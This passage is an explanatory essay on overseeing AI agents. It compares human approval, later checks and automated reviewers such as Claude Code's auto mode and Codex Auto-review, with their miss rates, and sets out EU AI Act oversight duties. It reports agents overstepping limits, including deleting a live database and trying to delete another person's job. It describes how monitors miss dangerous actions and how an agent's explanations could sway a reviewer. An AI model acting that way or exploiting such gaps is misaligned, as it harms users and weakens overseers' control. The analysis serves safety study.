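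The marks were based on the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. This may explain why the new interface made people quicker and more confident but not more accurate, although the study was too small to be conclusive. A checklist for the kettle would be more useful if each tick came from the order record.

### Correct, silently flawed and visibly failing work

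*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people often call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they did, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the error.

To compare them, the researchers had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a silent defect, which the supplied checks didn't catch, and in the other two it had an obvious defect, which made the checks fail. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

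Participants readily noticed visible failures, and they had to get the checks to pass before continuing. Silent defects were much harder, and participants fixed 28 of 71 (39%). After accounting for time spent, their typing and mouse movements were much the same on code with silent defects as on correct code. They still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect.

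Most of them had tried to check. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the supplied ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it this way | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect in other ways. The largest drop was between the number of participants who did any check and the number who did a relevant one. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the mistake. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

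After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed, and they then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent, and they understood the results better. Practice may also have helped. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful too, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

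A daily instruction to "check the agent's work" would probably lead the shop to do the kind of general check that missed most defects. Asking "Is the earlier kettle order still open?" is better because a wrong answer would reveal a specific mistake.

### When developers review

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers set limits before a task and often planned it with the agent. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. Reviewing the result afterwards was the form of oversight they discussed most.

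The developers reviewed code more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. This seems reasonable, since a developer can throw away a bad demonstration.

Some of the developers' shortcuts are riskier. They treated the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and assumed a quick look was enough to spot problems. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. But Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their plans, and the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the supplied tests. The developers also had a practical reason for shortcuts, because they had to review the code again after each revision. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers,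 so habits may differ at other workplaces.

### When a later check can replace approval

Checking afterwards spares the owner an interruption and lets her review a whole day's cancellations together. It can replace approval if the shop can undo the action and someone will notice a mistake early enough to repair it before the damage becomes permanent.

| Action | How to undo it | When it is too late | Is a later check enough? |
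|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to an order | Delete the note | After someone acts on it | Usually |
| Cancel an order | Reinstate it | After packing, or once the stock is gone | Yes, if someone checks before five and the stock is set aside |
| Refund £40 | Ask the customer to pay again | When the money leaves the shop | Only if the shop holds refunds first |
| Email forty customers | Send an apology | When the emails leave | No |
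| Delete a customer's account | Restore a backup | When the backup expires | Only if the shop has tested the backup |

A simple calculation shows why both conditions matter. As before, *L* is the loss from a mistake and *c* the reviewer's catch rate. Let *u* be the cost of undoing the mistake and *d* the chance that someone notices it in time. If the two kinds of check take equally long, the later one prevents more loss when

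*d* × (*L* − *u*) > *c* × *L*

If a mistake costs £60 and approval catches 17% of mistakes, the rate early in the sessions of Anthropic's experiment, approval prevents an average loss of £10.20 per mistake. If undoing the mistake costs £5, a later check does better as long as someone notices more than about 19% of mistakes in time. If undoing it costs £50, a later check saves only £10 per mistake even if the owner notices every one.

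A mistake can be easier to notice after the agent has acted, because new evidence arrives. If the agent cancels the lamp order, the customer may get a cancellation email and phone the shop to explain about her sister. But relying on customers to find mistakes is unfair to them, and some won't read the email until after the warehouse has packed the day's orders. A mistake that causes no complaint or visible failure can go unnoticed for much longer. The agent can also repeat it many times between checks, so a shop that reviews cancellations once a day also needs a daily limit on them.

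Developers can make more actions suitable for later checks by delaying their permanent effects. The shop could mark an order as cancelled at once but keep the stock reserved and hold the refund until the owner has reviewed the day's list. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works similarly. But a delay helps only if someone reviews the action during it, and it can't help when the action must happen immediately to be useful.

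Irreversible actions, such as disclosing private data or paying a stranger, still need approval. Magentic-UI, the browser agent in the trace studies, asks for approval before such actions and leaves the user to review the rest. The result of an approved action still needs to be checked, because the owner's "yes" doesn't show that the order system cancelled the right order.

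## When software approves in place of a person

Software can decide approval requests in place of a person. The shop's owner could have an automated reviewer, usually a second language model, judge each proposed cancellation and alert the owner only when something looks wrong. The main example in this section is auto mode in Claude Code. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode caught many more of the dangerous commands than people did. But the experimenters had planted those commands, whereas a reviewer in daily use has to judge the agent's own mistakes.

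### How auto mode decides

Many actions in Claude Code never reach the reviewer, a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's standing rules, then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder. Most other actions, such as shell commands that change something, go to the classifier, which by November 2026 was normally Claude Sonnet 5.

The classifier has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on an early version that ran on an older model.

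| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. If ten in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would miss about one more of them and avoid about 800 needless blocks. Many programmers would accept that, since they would soon switch off a reviewer that blocked one harmless action in twelve. The tradeoff is worse if the extra missed action deletes a company's live database.

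The classifier checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The actions it blocks by default include mass-deleting cloud storage, changing live systems and merging code that no person has approved. A user can clear most of these blocks by naming the exact action. According to Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a shared project's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. In a case adapted from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block this, because the job could belong to someone else.

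Some blocks, such as those on sending secrets or private code outside the organisation, can't be cleared by any instruction from the user. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. But the classifier has to recognise a leak to block it, and the early version missed 5.7% of the invented leaks. Users can also write deny rules, which take effect before the classifier and don't depend on a model's judgment. These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same command written in a different form. Using deny rules with the classifier covers some of the gaps in each.

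A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block deployments until the user lifts it. Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Summer Yue thought her instruction about her emails was lost this way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. Auto mode resumes once the person approves the action. In an unattended run, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with other work.

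This return to manual approval stops an agent from trying to get past a block indefinitely. But the person may not have followed the session for an hour, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent is going wrong or the classifier lacks a fact about the company's systems. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually result from such missing information, which may encourage them to approve quickly.

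### What the reviewer can see

When Claude Code sends an action to the classifier, it includes the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, but leaves out the agent's explanations and the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations to stop the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already agreed. On the 52 real cases, the classifier did worse with the explanations and results included. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

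This design would work poorly in the shop. The classifier would receive the owner's request to remove accidental duplicates and two calls to cancel orders, but not the orders themselves. It couldn't check whether order 1042 is a duplicate, and would have little basis for treating the kettle differently from the lamp.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain folders but has no network access. When it needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, a separate agent decides whether to approve it. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*.

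| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing in the working folder | Requests to leave the sandbox, and others that would need a person's approval |
| Sees the agent's messages and tool results | No, when Claude Code sends the request | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the person after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
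| How a person can override a refusal | By naming the exact action, except for absolute refusals | By approving one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |

The Codex reviewer could see that the kettle orders came four minutes apart and the lamp orders hours apart. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. The lamp cancellation might therefore look suspicious, but the reviewer would still have no information about the phone call. The extra material also contains more of the agent's mistaken reasoning, which the reviewer might accept.

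*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to an automated reviewer. Under manual approval, users would have received those 720 requests. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found another way forward in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

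The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented test cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions. It approved 99.1% of sampled real requests that users had approved. People approve many requests without looking at them closely, so the second figure measures convenience rather than safety.

### How far automated review has become the default

Auto mode began as a research preview for business teams, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the individual and team plans. In late October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. By November, auto mode was the default on every plan for Claude Code sessions that a person starts in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use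 Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Users and administrators can choose a different mode.

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 as an alternative to manual approval, and users can select it in their settings. By the end of that month, most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI was with Auto-review, measured by the amount of text the models processed.

Both companies tested their reviewers mainly on software work, where version control can undo many mistakes. Their results are weaker evidence of how well a reviewer would check an agent that issues refunds or writes to customers.

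### The flagged-session comparison

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious from about the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

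These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If those systems flagged 1,000 sessions in total in auto mode but only 380 in manual mode, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3%. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or the share it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule out this explanation.

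People also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if people review the agent's actions well. The comparison may also be biased in the other direction, because auto-mode sessions tend to run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm.

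The grading could also favour auto mode, because a grading model that misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier would undercount the harm the classifier let through. A better test would assign users to a mode at random and have people grade a random sample of all sessions. The published figures are consistent with auto mode being safer than ordinary manual approval, but they don't show how much safer.

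After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests by Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety.

As a further sign that auto mode works, Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a refusal. This is weak evidence, because the figure doesn't distinguish correct refusals from mistaken ones. If auto mode wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions, as its early version did, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would include at least one mistaken refusal.

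### Errors that the agent and reviewer share

A second opinion is less useful when it comes from a similar model. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in every 100 actions, and its reviewer misses 10% of harmful proposals. If their errors are unrelated, a harmful action gets through once in every 1,000 actions. But if the same situations mislead both, the rate could approach one in 100.

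In Claude Code, the agent and the default classifier are both Claude models. Anthropic says that if the usual classifier model is unavailable, the session's own model may review the agent's proposals, in which case it would be judging its own work.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier took this to cover a force-push. The agent that proposed the force-push had presumably read the request the same way. Similar training may have caused both errors, but a hurried person might also have read it that way. The classifier missed 17% of these real mistakes, compared with 11% of the planted commands in the experiment. But with only 52 real cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%, so the difference may be due to chance.

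Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two models have different jobs. The main agent is trying to finish a task, so it has a reason to treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. This should help with errors caused by too narrow a focus on the goal, but it can't help when both models lack the same fact, as with the lamp customer's phone call.

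A human reviewer may also fail to catch the commands that the software misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only about 5% of them. Ordinary code is a more independent check. For example, a rule that a refund can't exceed the price paid still applies when a language model misreads the owner's message.

### Misses that nobody sees

When the classifier refuses an action, Claude Code notifies the user and adds the action to a list of recent refusals, but an action the classifier wrongly approves looks to the user like any other tool call. Users therefore notice and complain about needless refusals far more than dangerous approvals, and each complaint is a reason to loosen the rules.

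OpenAI's snapshot shows how hard these misses would be to find. If all seven refusals were correct and the reviewer caught 90.3% of harmful requests, as it did in testing, we would expect a little under one harmful request among the 713 approvals. A person who reread a random tenth of the approvals would probably not find it.

Tests on real cases have the same limitation. Anthropic collected its 52 dangerous actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test could not include mistakes that everyone overlooked.

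Planted requests are a good partial answer, and they suit software better than people because a developer could run hundreds through an automated reviewer in an afternoon and repeat them after each update. But they only measure how well the reviewer catches mistakes that somebody thought to include.

### When users stop watching

Automated review also changes what the user does. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. One of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three finished code changes. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

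An engineer who wakes up to three finished changes can read the code, but it won't show everything the agent did overnight. If the agent also deleted a test server that another team was using, the deletion would appear only in the log, and he would need a reason to look there. He is still responsible for work he knows about mostly from the agent's summary.

Auto mode also encourages the agent not to stop for clarifying questions. In the shop, the agent might then never ask the open question about the second lamp that would remind the owner of the phone call.

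The main reply is that most users weren't watching carefully before. Many had already switched off the prompts or allowed almost every command, and for them an imperfect reviewer is a clear improvement. Anthropic makes this comparison too, but concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who carefully approves every action. This matters more now that auto mode is the default, because careful users get it too unless they choose otherwise.

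### Who then oversees the agent?

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some of the engineers in Vorwerck's article already follow a version of this advice. The Gusto engineer checks every call on live systems by hand. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

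The advice is sound but assumes that users can tell in advance when a session is high-stakes. The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working on a practice copy when it deleted the live database, so its user would have had no reason to leave auto mode. A rule that always requires a prompt for certain commands is safer than relying on the user to switch modes, and Claude Code applies such rules even in auto mode.

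Much of the oversight therefore moves to the person who writes the rules and tells the classifier which outside services to trust. In a company, this may be an administrator who never sees the sessions. The work is easy to get wrong. In Claude Code's settings, for example, adding a rule to a list without the keyword that keeps the defaults discards every built-in rule on that list. Making this mistake with the list of absolute refusals removes the rule against data leaks.

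The programmer Simon Willison wants to concentrate on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This seems the most robust approach, because it limits the damage even when the agent, the reviewer and the user are all wrong. In the shop, a daily cap on refunds would limit the losses, whoever approves the refunds.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The rules probably don't cover an agent that cancels duplicate kettle orders, or most coding agents.

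The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The table lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate, and how each item might apply to approval requests.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible meaning for an approval request |
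|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Know which facts the agent can't see, and have access to its log |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Know how often reviewers miss planted requests |
| Interpret the output correctly | See the exact operation and its consequences |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Have a "refuse" button that works and a way to undo the action |
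| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Have a stop control that doesn't depend on the model |

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule in policing and border control.

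An automated reviewer could therefore be one of the safeguards in a high-risk system, but it could not be the only overseer, because the article requires oversight by "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. A company would still need someone who can follow what the system does and stop it.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

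### Official guidance on agents

Guidance from 2026 deals with agents more directly than the AI Act does, but it isn't legally binding. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for communications and media, advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and to regularly audit whether that oversight still works. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the country's digital ministry (MDDI) says the concern is that people come to trust a system too much because it has performed reliably in the past.

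In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance calls for keeping human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

Like Anthropic's advice, both documents support having software handle routine actions and people decide the serious ones. IMDA's call for audits is the more useful addition, because requiring approval does not show how well people judge the requests.

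### Whether a click counts as oversight

Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, adding an approval button does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that if software ranks job applicants, a manager's signature on the final choice doesn't lower the system's risk class. Arthur Cox, another Irish law firm, also reads the draft as making human oversight a condition of complying with the rules, not a way to avoid them.

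A click alone is also unlikely to meet the oversight duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A log of approvals is similarly inadequate because it proves that someone pressed a button, but not that they understood the request or were free to refuse it.

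Suppose a recruiter has to confirm 300 automated rejections a day and sees only each applicant's name and score. He can override the system with a button, so the company could argue that it meets Article 14's requirement for effective oversight. But he can't interpret the scores, and with under two minutes for each applicant he has little chance to notice an error, so it would be hard to call his oversight effective. No court has had the chance to rule on this, because the duties don't apply yet.

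### Who answers for a bad approval

Approval records can also shift blame onto the person who clicked "approve". IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions. This is reasonable when the instructions are realistic. If they require the recruiter to examine every case thoroughly but his workload makes that impossible, the record will show that he broke the rules, while his employer, who set the workload, appears to have had a sound procedure.

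A fairer test is whether the person had the information, time and authority to decide differently. If the shop's owner took the lamp customer's phone call and then approved the cancellation without reading it, the mistake is hers. If a weekend assistant approved it and nobody had told him about the call, the fault lies in the process that sent him a question he couldn't answer, even though his name is in the log.

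When an automated reviewer approves an action, no person has clicked to approve it. The Gusto engineer says "you're still responsible for what happens". That is fair for him, because he knows the tool's limits and decides when to leave auto mode. It is less convincing for a user who got auto mode by default and saw one notice about it. The vendor chose the default and knows more about the reviewer's miss rate than its users do, so it should share the responsibility.

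IMDA warns that accountability becomes diffuse when several parties help run an agent, and recommends defining their responsibilities clearly. The shop could decide in advance who sets the refund limit, who tests the reviewer after an update and who reads the log. The log should record who or what made each decision and what information they had. If it records only "approved" for the lamp, nobody can tell later whether the assistant was careless or lacked the information it needed to get the decision right.
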